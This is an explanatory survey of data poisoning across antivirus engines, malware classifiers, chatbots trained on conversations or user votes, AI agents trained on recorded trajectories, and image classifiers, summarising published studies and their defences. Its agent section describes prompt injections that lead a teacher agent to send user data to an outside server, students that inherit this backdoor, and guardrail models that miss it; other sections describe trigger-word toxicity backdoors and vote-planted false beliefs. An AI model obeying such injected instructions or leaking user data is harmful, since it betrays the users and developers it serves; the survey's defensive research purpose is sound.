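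Leading antivirus companies and other software firms discussed the attacks at a closed meeting in Berlin in October 2013, during an industry conference. They compared incidents and worked on a plan, but didn't identify the culprit. Eugene Kaspersky recalls two theories: that another antivirus company was responsible, or that a powerful group was adjusting its malware to avoid detection.

Microsoft also changed its own system to detect altered clean files automatically and to require a match on the whole file for the simpler signatures, so that a signature for an altered copy would no longer match the original. Matching whole files reduces false positives, but malware authors can escape such a signature by changing a single byte. Microsoft also stopped giving its automation credit for detections, and asked companies that shared samples to attest to where they had got them.

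### The accusation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky Lab employees had accused the company of secretly causing false positives in competitors' products, including those of Microsoft, AVG and Avast. They said it had done so on and off for more than ten years, most often between 2009 and 2013. According to them, researchers spent weeks or months working out how rival products detected malware, then inserted bad code into common software and sent the altered files anonymously to VirusTotal. Eugene Kaspersky allegedly ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish smaller competitors that he thought were copying his product. The former employees also said the company stepped up the sabotage after its 2010 complaints about copying had little effect.

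Kaspersky Lab denied all the accusations, and Eugene Kaspersky called them complete nonsense. In its official statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) described the 2010 test as a single experiment with 20 harmless files, which it had made public straight away. It also said that an unknown party had attacked it in 2012 in the same way as its competitors.

Judging by the companies' accounts, somebody almost certainly distributed altered files, but the reporting doesn't establish who. The accusation against Kaspersky Lab comes from two anonymous people who said they were in the small group that knew of the operation. They declined to describe any attack in detail, and Reuters wrote that it had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident. It's also unproven that one party was behind all the files. AVG's waves began years before the incidents at Kaspersky Lab and Microsoft, and Avast's chief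 operating officer suspected well-equipped malware writers who wanted to have fun at the industry's expense.

Others in the industry were mostly sceptical. Liam O'Murchu of Symantec wrote that his company had investigated the attacks and had some suspects, but Kaspersky Lab wasn't among them, according to SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky Denies Faking Malware to Hurt Competitors*. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin, a publication that tests security products, thought a competitor would gain too little from such attacks, since only a false positive on a very important file would damage a company's reputation. His argument is reasonable, but the former employees described resentment of copying as a motive alongside commercial gain.

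Companies can defend against these attacks without settling the question. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit, because the whole industry relied on trust and he wanted to fix that. In Hawes's tests, false positives had already become less likely to spread between products in the year or two before the accusation.

### Lists of known software

In early 2015, VirusTotal began collecting details of legitimate files directly from large software developers, in a scheme called "trusted source". When an antivirus engine flags one of these files, VirusTotal alerts the company responsible and leaves the detection out of the total it displays. It also tags the file when sending it to other antivirus companies, so that they can ignore the mistaken verdict. Virus Bulletin's *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015) places the scheme alongside another industry effort,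 the Clean file Metadata eXchange.

In the example of the four companies, this interrupts the copying because B would receive A's detection along with a notice that the file came from a known developer. VirusTotal announced that antivirus companies had fixed over 6,000 false positives after one week, with Microsoft as the only participating developer. Wrong verdicts were therefore common even on files from one of the world's largest software companies. It is unknown how many of them anyone had caused deliberately.

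The scheme doesn't recognise an altered copy as harmless, presumably because the copy is no longer the file the developer registered. A company may still label the copy malicious and write a signature that also matches the original. But VirusTotal would probably notice the mistake when somebody next uploaded the genuine file. New versions are harder to protect, because a list covers them only once the developer has added them. Kaspersky Lab's false positives began when new versions came out.

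VirusTotal initially invited only very large developers. Its present service, VirusTotal Monitor, lets developers upload their own software for regular scanning once VirusTotal staff have verified their identity. If an antivirus company's engine flags one of the files, the company receives the file and its ownership details, according to VirusTotal's *Antivirus Partners*. The verification matters because an attacker who could register files as legitimate could poison the list of good software too.

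### The VirusTotal case in MITRE's catalogue

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US research non-profit MITRE, includes a case of suspected poisoning through VirusTotal. A researcher at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in samples of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks people's files and demands payment. Many of the samples had arrived on the platform within a short time. They contained the same text strings, shared 74% to 98% of their code, and had identical compilation times. According to the copy of the original text in Hack Liberty's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, someone had used a tool called metame to rewrite one program into many variants. Some of the variants didn't run, but antivirus engines still assigned them to the family.

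There is little evidence for the case study's claim that these samples poisoned a dataset used to train malware classifiers. The original entry lists no source, and the later record by AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, credits McAfee's research team but adds no measurements. Neither identifies a classifier that performed worse after training on the files. The shared strings and compilation time are good evidence that the samples had one origin, but not of the sender's intent. Someone testing which variants escaped detection might have uploaded the same files.

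Antivirus engines often flag malware that doesn't run. Canto and colleagues examined 4,119 samples collected by decoy computers and found that 1,045 were corrupted, mostly because of interrupted downloads. Most antivirus products still classified them as malicious. That may be sensible for warning a user who has just tried to download malware, but it is less sensible for labeling training data. If hundreds of broken variants enter a training set, a classifier may learn to recognize traces of the tool that rewrote them instead of anything the ransomware does. The ATLAS case shows how an attacker could cause this, but at most it suggests that somebody tried.

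### The same samples under different labels

In the incidents described so far, the label "malicious" was either wrong or applied to too much of a file. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) studied the opposite error, in which modified malware enters a training set labeled as harmless. They also trained classifiers on the same samples with correct labels, so their study directly tests how much the labels matter.

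The researchers used two collections of real Windows malware, one covering 17 malware families and the other 14 broader types, such as trojans and spyware. They ran five programs that alter malware to get it past a classifier while trying to preserve what it does. These programs add unused sections, insert content from harmless software, remove digital signatures or compress the file. One of the five ran in two configurations, against different classifiers. For each original file, the researchers kept at most one altered version, mainly the one rated least malicious by EMBER, a widely used academic malware classifier. This left 44,347 altered samples for the families and 33,596 for the types. EMBER missed the altered versions of 98.4% and 92.2%, respectively, of the originals it had detected.

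In the poisoning experiment, a hypothetical company collects altered malware for its training set and lets another classifier label it. The parameter τ (tau) is the share of altered samples that this classifier mislabels as harmless. Suppose 500 of 100,000 training files are altered malware, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. If τ is 0, all 500 are labelled "malicious", and training on them is adversarial training. If τ is 0.1, 50 of them are labelled "harmless". If τ is 1, all 500 are labelled "harmless", which is the most damaging case.

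Košťál and Jureček trained a new classifier for each combination of eleven values of τ and nine poisoning rates from 0.1% to 20%, or 99 classifiers for each collection. They used EMBER's features and its type of model, a large set of decision trees, but different training data. They removed some of the original files to keep the numbers of harmless and malicious examples balanced. They then tested each classifier on ordinary files to measure how well it did its normal job, and on altered samples held back from training to measure how much altered malware it missed.

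| Share of altered samples labelled harmless (τ) | Malware families: 26.1% got through before | Malware types: 72.9% got through before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Fewer got through, with minor exceptions | Fewer got through |
| 0.2 | Many more got through at every poisoning rate | Fewer got through |
| 0.3 | Many more got through at every poisoning rate | Fewer got through at some poisoning rates |
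| 1 | 92.8% got through at a poisoning rate of 0.5% | More got through, even at low poisoning rates |

Adding the same kind of samples strengthened the classifier when nearly all the labels were right, but ruined its defence against altered malware when they were wrong. More samples help when τ is low and generally do more harm when it is high, so collecting more doesn't solve the problem.

The decision threshold may explain why the family classifier got worse at τ = 0.2, even though four out of five altered samples still had the right label. EMBER gives each file a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a file as malicious above 0.871 to keep false positives rare. A model that has seen similar files labelled "malicious" 80% of the time might give the next one a score of about 0.8, just below the threshold, while 90% would give a score of about 0.9, just above it. If the retrained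 classifiers used a similar threshold, a small share of wrong labels could be enough to make them miss malware.

The poisoning hardly affected performance on ordinary files. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of detections that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The family classifier scored 0.9960 before poisoning. With 0.5% of the training files altered and mislabelled, it still scored 0.9960, even though 92.8% of altered malware evaded it. The lowest F1 score among all 99 family classifiers was 0.9890. A release test would probably have passed all of them unless its trusted set included altered malware.

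The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The family classifier had learned from many similar files and did badly on others, detecting only 27.5% of the malware in the collection of types. Its jump from 26.1% to 92.8% may therefore overstate the effect on a commercial product. The altered samples used for testing came from the same five programs as those used for training, so the improvement at low values of τ may not extend to new methods of alteration. The researchers also didn't check whether the altered samples still worked, so some of the "mislabelled" files may have been harmless, like the broken variants in the ATLAS case.

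They also set τ by hand instead of measuring it. Their other results give some idea of realistic values. EMBER classified 92.5% of the final family samples as harmless, so a company that used it to label them would be close to the worst case. Most leading antivirus products detected the altered files much more reliably, and EMBER2024, a newer version, was hard for all the programs to fool. Retraining is therefore riskiest when the model that attackers have been practising on also labels the new samples. An independent classifier should do better, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes.

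Scanning a file with many antivirus engines helps to label it correctly, but sometimes they all miss the same malware. EMBER2024 includes 6,315 malicious files that every engine on VirusTotal initially missed. A company that treated files without detections as harmless would have mislabeled them all. It could wait a few weeks and scan the files again, since antivirus companies revise their verdicts. Canto and colleagues scanned samples daily for at least 30 days and recorded 10,314 changes to the names that engines gave them. Waiting would correct some labels, but it would also leave the current detector exposed for longer to the attacks that had just evaded it.

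## Chatbots and agents trained on their own conversations and logs

A chatbot can learn from conversations without labels, by imitating what its users write, whereas antivirus companies have to label a file before they can train on it. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours because it was posting racist messages. Microsoft first explained that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016). Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), published the next day, blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not say what the vulnerability was or whether Tay had trained on the abuse.

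Most of the public evidence suggests that Tay repeated users' abuse, though it may also have learned from it. Tay repeated whatever a user sent it after the words "repeat after me". The Verge, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest simply copied users. An analyst writing on Exploring Possibility Space (2016) first called the incident poisoning, then withdrew the claim after finding no sign that Tay had reused the planted text. However, a catalogue of attacks that Microsoft and MITRE released in 2020 lists users' messages as Tay's training data, according to a copy on Hack Liberty. Microsoft's involvement gives that entry some weight, but it cites only the company's 2016 post.

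### Retraining on hostile conversations

In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a chatbot trains on abuse. They studied dialog-based learning, in which a developer periodically fine-tunes a chatbot on its recent conversations. Each message from a user becomes an example of a good reply to the three turns before it. The developer leaves out the chatbot's own messages to avoid reinforcing its mistakes, so users write every reply in the training set.

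The researchers attacked two small chatbots. They made one, DD-BART, by training an open language model on 13,118 everyday dialogues from websites for learners of English. The other was a version of Meta's BlenderBot, whose training had emphasised traits such as empathy. Other chatbots stood in for ordinary users, because conversations with real people would have been expensive and ethically questionable. Each attacked chatbot took part in 24,000 ten-turn conversations, and each training run used a random half of the resulting examples.

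In the simpler of two attacks, software posing as a user joined some of the conversations and wrote something toxic whenever it had a turn. The injection rate is the share of conversations that contain at least one toxic message. After one round of retraining, the researchers sent the chatbots new messages and measured how many of the replies were toxic. The table gives the result of the most effective attack in each case:

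| Injection rate (share of conversations) | DD-BART, harmless messages | BlenderBot, harmless messages | DD-BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.20% | 13.8% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 37.8% | 31.8% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 7.6% | 60.5% | 43.2% |

At an injection rate of 1%, polite users would hardly notice the attack, but rude ones would get a toxic reply up to 14% of the time. The attacker wrote several toxic messages in a row, so most of the poisoned examples probably showed one toxic message following another, and the chatbots learned that pattern first. A release test that used only polite questions would miss nearly all of these toxic replies. The true rates may also be higher than those in the table, because the classifier that counted toxic replies detected only about two thirds of the toxic messages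 in its own test.

Abuse that fitted the conversation was often more effective than unrelated abuse. At an injection rate of 30%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 1.5% of harmless messages when the abuse came from unrelated tweets, and to 22% when a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments wrote it. An attacker no longer needs to train such a chatbot, since the researchers also got a general-purpose language model to write abuse with suitable instructions.

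The other attack planted a backdoor. The attacker first sent a harmless message containing a trigger word and followed it with abuse in their next turn. At an injection rate of 10%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of harmless messages that contained the trigger, but only 1.3% of those that didn't. BlenderBot's rate of toxic replies to messages with the trigger rose from 6% to 71% when the researchers used more repetitive abuse. The repetition would also make the attack easier to catch by looking for near-duplicates.

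### Filtering out the abuse

The researchers then tested three defences that rely on a toxicity classifier. A training filter removes toxic examples before retraining. A two-stage filter also checks replies before the chatbot sends them. With control tags, the developer keeps the toxic examples but marks them as toxic, then asks the retrained chatbot for clean replies. The researchers also tried the training filter with Perspective, a widely used content-moderation service, in place of their own classifier.

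They tested each defence against ordinary abuse and against abuse that an attacker had reworded with synonyms to fool toxicity classifiers. The attacker used a different classifier for practice and needed no access to the developer's. These are DD-BART's rates of toxic replies to toxic messages, at an injection rate of 30%:

| Defence | Ordinary abuse | Reworded abuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.8% |
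| Training filter, researchers' classifier | 5.9% | 36.7% |
| Training filter, Perspective | 10.9% | 31.0% |
| Two-stage filter | 5.4% | 18.2% |
| Control tags | 6.6% | 33.5% |

The figures for ordinary abuse may be too favourable. Except in the Perspective test, the same classifier supported the defence and counted the toxic replies, so abuse it didn't recognise could enter the training set and go uncounted in the results. For the reworded abuse, the researchers first retrained the counting classifier to recognise it.

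A developer may also not know what kind of abuse to expect. When Weeks and colleagues trained a filter only on insults, it caught 70% of the toxic examples aimed at DD-BART, compared with 97% for the full classifier. Their simulation didn't include user accounts, so they couldn't test whether identifying the people who wrote the abuse would work better.

### Scoring people as well as messages

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) studied messages that the public sent to the company's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. Abuse was therefore common even without an organised attack, at about 13% of all messages.

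The researchers built a benchmark in which simulated users supply messages and label them safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. The messages came from an existing collection with reliable labels, so the researchers could control the errors they added. Each user had about ten messages, and the training set had only 200. In the main test, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

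The most successful method had four steps:

1. Split the messages into several parts, and predict the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others.
2. Count how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions, and discard all messages from users who disagree too often.
3. Among the remaining users' messages, discard those whose labels disagree with the predictions.
4. Train the final classifier on what is left.

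The researchers also tried steps 2 and 3 separately. The table shows the final classifier's error rate, averaged over safe and unsafe messages, so guessing would give 50%. The last column covers what the researchers call gaslight trolls, who supply only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and label them all safe.

| What the developer discards | No trolls | Trolls who mislabel 80% | Gaslight trolls |
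|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users and messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| All troll data, identified perfectly | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Scoring people helps because weak evidence from each message adds up. Suppose the classifier in step 1 is right 70% of the time. It disagrees with 30% of an honest user's labels and 62% of a troll's. A troll is therefore only about twice as likely as an honest user to disagree with it on a single message. But if the classifier's errors are independent, a troll is about 26 times as likely to disagree with it on exactly seven messages out of ten.

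Discarding only suspicious users was less effective than discarding only suspicious messages, and the large gain came from doing both. Discarding users lost the trolls' correct labels, which the classifier could have used, and kept the wrong labels of any troll below the threshold.

Gaslight trolls are a serious problem for retraining loops because an attacker may have a new kind of attack that the current model doesn't recognise. Every method that discarded data left the final classifier worse than it was with no filtering. The researchers suggest this is partly because they lacked correctly labelled examples of such messages. The malware experiment by Košťál and Jureček had a similar weakness when the classifier labelling new samples missed the altered ones.

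BlenderBot's real conversations resembled this difficult case, since users hadn't labelled their own messages and every message counted as safe by default. Ju and colleagues therefore used an existing safety classifier to score 527 messages from 81 conversations. Combining each message's score with the average score of the same user's other messages identified poor messages better than the message's score alone. They didn't train a chatbot on the filtered conversations, but Meta's researchers wrote in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that they planned to use user-based methods to filter the data for continual learning.

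Attackers can respond by spreading their messages over many accounts, which leaves the developer little evidence about each one, or by behaving well most of the time. In the example above, a troll who mislabels one message in ten disagrees with the classifier 34% of the time, barely more often than an honest user. Ju and colleagues also trained only once and left open whether repeated rounds would compound or correct the errors.

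### Votes on answers

Some chatbots let users rate an answer up or down, and providers can use these ratings for preference tuning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people liked. A provider can train a second model to predict the ratings and then train the chatbot to get high predicted ratings, or it can train the chatbot on the ratings directly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a direct method that uses pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is another, and it needs only single answers, each rated up or down.

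KTO compares the probability that the model gives an answer now with the probability before tuning:

*r* = log(current probability / original probability)

Training then reduces

loss = 1 − σ(*f* × β × (*r* − *z*))

Here *f* is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β is a constant, and *z* measures how far the model's answers overall have moved from the original model's. Reducing the loss makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true or who voted on it.

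*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on models trained on users' votes, in which the attacker controls only the prompt and the vote. Earlier researchers had planted backdoors through human feedback, but they typically assumed an attacker who could also write the answers. Training on votes looks safer than training on users' messages because the model writes the answers, but the attacker can word the prompt so that the model sometimes gives a false answer and sometimes a true one, then upvote only the false one. The prompt has to produce both because the attacker can't upvote a false answer the model never gives, and upvoting one it always gives would change little.

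The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 rated answers, of which the attacker supplied 200 (10%). In one experiment, the attacker tried to train the model to treat an invented animal as real. The model then picked the false statement on 51% of two-choice questions, up from 5%, or on 65% if the attacker had included the target question in the prompts. With fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed in either case.

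The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as it would with other users, than when it chose between two statements. On questions about the invented animal and the financial news, it went back to its old answers in tests with up to 5,000 rated answers, even when the attacker supplied 40% of them. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned answers out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

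Insecure code was an exception. The attacker upvoted programs that skipped a standard security check on internet connections, and the retrained model then left out the check in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it's easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If so, attackers who use votes are more likely to spread bad behaviors than invented facts.

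### What the voting attack assumes

The result holds only if the provider trains on votes from the public, keeps the prompts that the attacker wrote, and lets one person supply hundreds of examples. The prompts in the experiment were unusual enough that a provider might filter them out. Limiting each user to ten votes would force the attacker to use at least 20 accounts to cast the 200 votes.

The other 1,800 rated answers came from a general collection, so probably few of them concerned the attacker's subject. Real users who saw a false claim about a well-known subject might vote against it, so obscure subjects should be easier targets. Rare words were easier to poison in SpamBayes for a similar reason.

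The attacker also supplied a large share of the examples. In the financial-news experiment, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, a poisoning rate of about 1%, still produced a success rate of 73%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, which agrees with a finding from the same year about documents used to train language models from scratch. But if a provider collected a million votes between updates, 100 poisoned votes would be a poisoning rate of 0.01%, far below any rate they tested.

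The training method also seems to matter. The researchers call the effects of DPO comparable to those of KTO, but their figures for DPO are much lower, at 11% for two-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. They got GPT-5, a much larger model, to give the planted answer in 43% of attempts, but they tested only the prompting and didn't train GPT-5 on the votes. Providers may also have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

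### Agents recorded in a hostile environment

An AI agent carries out tasks by using software tools or a web browser. To train a cheaper agent, a developer can record a stronger model, the teacher, performing many tasks and then fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on the recordings. Each recording contains the teacher's inputs and actions at each step.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines an attacker who controls something the teacher encounters, such as a web page or a tool's output. Using an ordinary prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions there telling the teacher to send the user's data to an outside server. If the teacher obeys, its recording shows the theft as part of the task, and a student trained on that recording learns to imitate it.

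The researchers tested this on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent worked in customer service for a simulated shop, and 200 of the 4,000 training examples (5%) were poisoned. In WebArena, it used simulated websites, and 1,242 of about 54,000 examples (2.3%) were poisoned. The WebArena recordings also had to pass a quality check. One language model inferred the agent's goal in each recording, and another kept only the recordings that made sense for that goal. The poisoned examples in the training set had passed this check, which wasn't designed to detect theft.

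The researchers then showed the student the same hidden instructions that the teacher had seen:

| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student obeyed the instructions before training | 17% | 41% |
| Student obeyed the instructions after training | 100% | 92% |
| Student completed its task before training | 23% | 0.6% |
| Student completed its task after training | 44% | 16% |

The poisoned recordings made the student better at its job, so a developer who looked only at task completion would be pleased with them. That improvement may explain some of the increase in obedience. The student could hardly operate a website before training, and learning to do so from clean recordings might also have made it better at carrying out hidden instructions. A student trained only on clean recordings would therefore be a fairer comparison than an untrained one. The test used the exact injection text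 from training, so it doesn't show that the student became more obedient to other injections.

A developer who notices the injection in such a recording can train the agent to ignore similar instructions, as OpenAI does with its browser agent. If nobody notices it, the recording looks like a success, and training on it teaches the student model to obey injected instructions. This attacker therefore wants to avoid detection, unlike someone poisoning a jailbreak detector.

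### Fewer recordings and further training

In separate experiments, the attacker supplied poisoned examples directly, so the researchers could vary the number. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples alongside 4,000 clean ones had no effect, and 80 made the agent leak data in 1% of tasks, but 100 made it do so in 97%. On WebArena, the attack first had some effect at 225 poisoned examples, about 0.5% of the training set, and succeeded 99% of the time at 454. Because these increases are so sharp, a developer can't assume that halving the number of poisoned examples halves the risk.

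Larger models weren't safer. With 5% of the τ-Bench examples poisoned, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against a model with 3 billion parameters and almost every time against models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

Further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoor either. The researchers took models trained on data that was 25% or 50% malicious and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. They also used reinforcement learning on a model trained with 5% poisoned examples, rewarding it for completing clean tasks. Task completion rose from 35% to 45%, but the attack's success rate stayed above 99%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the training never penalised the agent for leaking data. Even if it had appeared, an agent that leaked the data and completed the task would have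 earned the full reward.

### Guardrails that missed the theft

Boisvert and colleagues also checked whether existing guardrail models, which classify text as safe or harmful, could find the poisoned examples from the hostile environment before training:

| Guardrail | τ-Bench, poisoned examples caught | τ-Bench, false positive rate | WebArena, poisoned examples caught | WebArena, false positive rate |
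|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| AprielGuard | 9.7% | 6.5% | 69.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20.8% | 50.3% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

AprielGuard did well on WebArena, but it would still have left more than 370 poisoned examples. The researchers argue that these would be enough, since 225 had some effect in the direct attack. This is plausible, but the direct attack used different hidden text and a smaller training set. Training a student on the filtered examples would be a better test.

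GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged addresses and credit card numbers, which are normal in customer service. It often flagged a poisoned recording at the wrong step, which the researchers counted as a miss. A developer who discarded every flagged recording would therefore remove more of the poisoned ones than the table shows, but would lose about half the clean data.

Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught nothing, and the researchers think the hidden instructions manipulated the guardrails as well as the agent. Attackers can also poison a guardrail through its training data if its developer retrains it on caught attacks.

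Guardrails didn't help much while the trained agent was running either. Granite Guardian and another guardrail, LlamaFirewall, left the attack's success rate at 100% on τ-Bench. On WebArena, LlamaFirewall reduced it from 92% to 85%, and Granite Guardian didn't reduce it at all.

The researchers attribute these failures to judging each step in isolation. Sending customer data to another server may be part of a legitimate task, so a reviewer can only recognise the theft by comparing the action with what the user asked for. The developer could instead limit the servers an agent can send data to, which would block this theft even if the guardrails missed it. But the researchers point out that an attacker could instead train the agent to delete data, change permissions, or email the data through a service the developer has approved.

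## Image classifiers trained on stored adversarial examples

Poisoning is easier to study in image classifiers than in chatbots or agents, because researchers can measure exactly how much an attacker changed each input. A typical adversarial example is a photograph whose pixels have been changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier give a wrong answer. These images can poison a model trained on them, even if the developer stored them with correct labels. Since 2021, researchers have disagreed about how well adversarial training protects a model against poisoned images.

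### Fresh attacks and stored attacks

In its standard form, adversarial training looks for the model parameters *θ* that give

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, and the loss *L* is high when the model gets the label wrong. The perturbation *δ* is the change to the image, and *ε* limits its size. Researchers often set *ε* to 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. For each image, the inner step searches for the permitted change that increases the current model's loss the most. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed image.

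In adversarial training, the inner step computes perturbations against the current model throughout training, and outsiders play no part in it. A stored collection contains fixed perturbations computed against an earlier model. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that adversarial training teaches a model to classify everything within a certain distance of each image correctly, while a model trained on a fixed collection only has to fit those exact images. An attacker can compute new perturbations against the retrained model, so the collection becomes outdated. Attackers can also tamper with a stored collection if they supply its images.

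### Correct labels on misleading images

Fowl and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then altered every training image, within a limit of 8/255, to raise that classifier's loss as much as possible, and kept the original labels. A new classifier trained on the altered images got only 6.3% of ordinary test images right, below the 10% expected from guessing and the 94.6% achieved after training on clean images.

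The size of the changes doesn't explain this, because random noise within the same limit only lowered accuracy to 90.5%. The attack also worked on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers steered all the images of each class towards a particular wrong class, and accuracy fell from 66.6% to 1.5%.

Suppose a perturbation makes the first classifier mistake a dog for a cat by adding faint patterns that the classifier associates with cats. The image is still labeled "dog", so the new classifier learns that these patterns indicate dogs. When it receives an unaltered photograph of a cat, it detects the same patterns and classifies the photograph as "dog".

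Several checks support this explanation. The new classifier fitted almost all the altered training images but recognised only 6.2% of the same images without the alterations. When the researchers steered each class towards a fixed wrong class, the new classifier confused exactly those pairs. When they gave each altered image the label the first classifier had wrongly assigned to it, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 75.7%. A defender couldn't normally use this relabelling, because it requires the attacker's classifier.

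A human reviewer would approve every label in this training set, so this is clean-label poisoning. A developer would get the same kind of set by storing successful attacks with correct labels and training on nothing else. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) launched new attacks on a classifier trained this way, and it misclassified every attacked image. This is only weak evidence that stored attacks give no protection, because the classifier's accuracy was already low before the new attacks.

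### The case for adversarial training as a defence

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, argued that adversarial training protects against this kind of poisoning. If an attacker has moved an image by at most *ε*, the original image lies within *ε* of the altered one. Adversarial training on the altered image considers every change up to *ε*, including the one that restores the original. The worst loss it finds must therefore be at least as high as the loss on the original image. Averaged over all images, this gives

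loss on the original images ≤ worst-case loss on the altered images

A model with a low worst-case loss on poisoned data must also have a low loss on clean data, even if the attacker altered every image.

The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct, the defender's limit is at least as large as the attacker's when measured in the same way, and the model achieves a low worst-case loss. It covers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly, but not robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly when somebody attacks them.

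In the experiments on CIFAR-10, six poisoning methods with a limit of 8/255 reduced clean accuracy after ordinary training from 94.6% to between 9% and 61%. With adversarial training at the same limit, clean accuracy was between 82.8% and 86.7% for all six, compared with 85.2% when the training data was clean. One method added the same random pattern to every image in a class. Ordinary training then produced a classifier that apparently relied on the pattern and ignored the photographs.

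Adversarial training offers protection, but it lowered clean accuracy by more than nine percentage points even without an attack. Fowl and colleagues confirmed that it largely defeated their own poison, raising accuracy to 83%, but warned that the loss of clean accuracy can be much greater on large datasets. They cite an ImageNet classifier whose accuracy fell from 76% to 48%.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted the idea to attackers who want a model to misclassify one chosen image or to respond to a backdoor. Their method generates fresh poison during training. For each small batch of training images, the defender:

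1. divides the batch at random into stand-in poisons and stand-in targets;
2. picks a wrong label for the targets;
3. alters the poisons so that training on them would push the model towards that wrong label;
4. trains the model on the whole batch with the original labels.

Gradient matching, an attack on a single image, succeeds with only 1% of the training images altered. The defence reduced its success rate from 90% to 0% in 20 trials, and that of another attack from 70% to 10%. In a backdoor test, the attacker put a small logo on 5% of the training images. A simpler version of the defence, which pasted random pieces of other images into the training images, reduced the backdoor's success rate from 80% to 26% and hardly affected accuracy.

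In a test where the developer retrained only the last layer of a network, this defence lowered accuracy from 92% to 89%, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 78%. But the defender still has to guess how much an attacker will alter the images, and the experiments didn't cover attacks on overall accuracy.

### Perturbations that survive adversarial training

In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) designed a poison to survive adversarial training. Earlier poisons were generated with ordinary classifiers and relied on faint patterns that adversarial training trains a model to ignore. They generated theirs with a classifier undergoing adversarial training, so the perturbations contained features that such training preserves. They also steered every image in a class towards the same wrong class. The poison failed when they picked the wrong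 class at random for each image.

In 2022, Tao and colleagues instead made each image easier to classify correctly by strengthening faint patterns that belong to its class. The table shows both attacks on CIFAR-10, with every training image altered. Robust accuracy is measured against attacks of up to 8/255.

| Poison | Poison limit | Limit in adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
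|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (inducing-noise study) | – | 8/255 | 85.1% | 51.7% |
| Inducing noise | 32/255 | 8/255 | 56.5% | 0.6% |
| Inducing noise | 32/255 | 16/255 | 67.4% | 44.3% |
| Inducing noise | 32/255 | 32/255 | 32.5% | 27.8% |
| None (strengthened-pattern study) | – | 8/255 | 82.2% | 50.6% |
| Strengthened patterns | 8/255 | 8/255 | 88.1% | 37.6% |
| Strengthened patterns | 8/255 | 14/255 | 80.0% | 52.9% |

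The inducing noise removed almost all robustness, and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, robust accuracy also fell from 57% to below 1%. The attacker's limit of 32/255 was four times the defender's, so the result doesn't contradict the 2021 guarantee. When the defender also trained at 32/255, the poison lowered clean accuracy by only two points. But adversarial training at this limit gave a clean accuracy of only 34.5% even on unpoisoned images. An attacker who can make larger changes can therefore force the defender to accept either the poison's damage or low clean accuracy.

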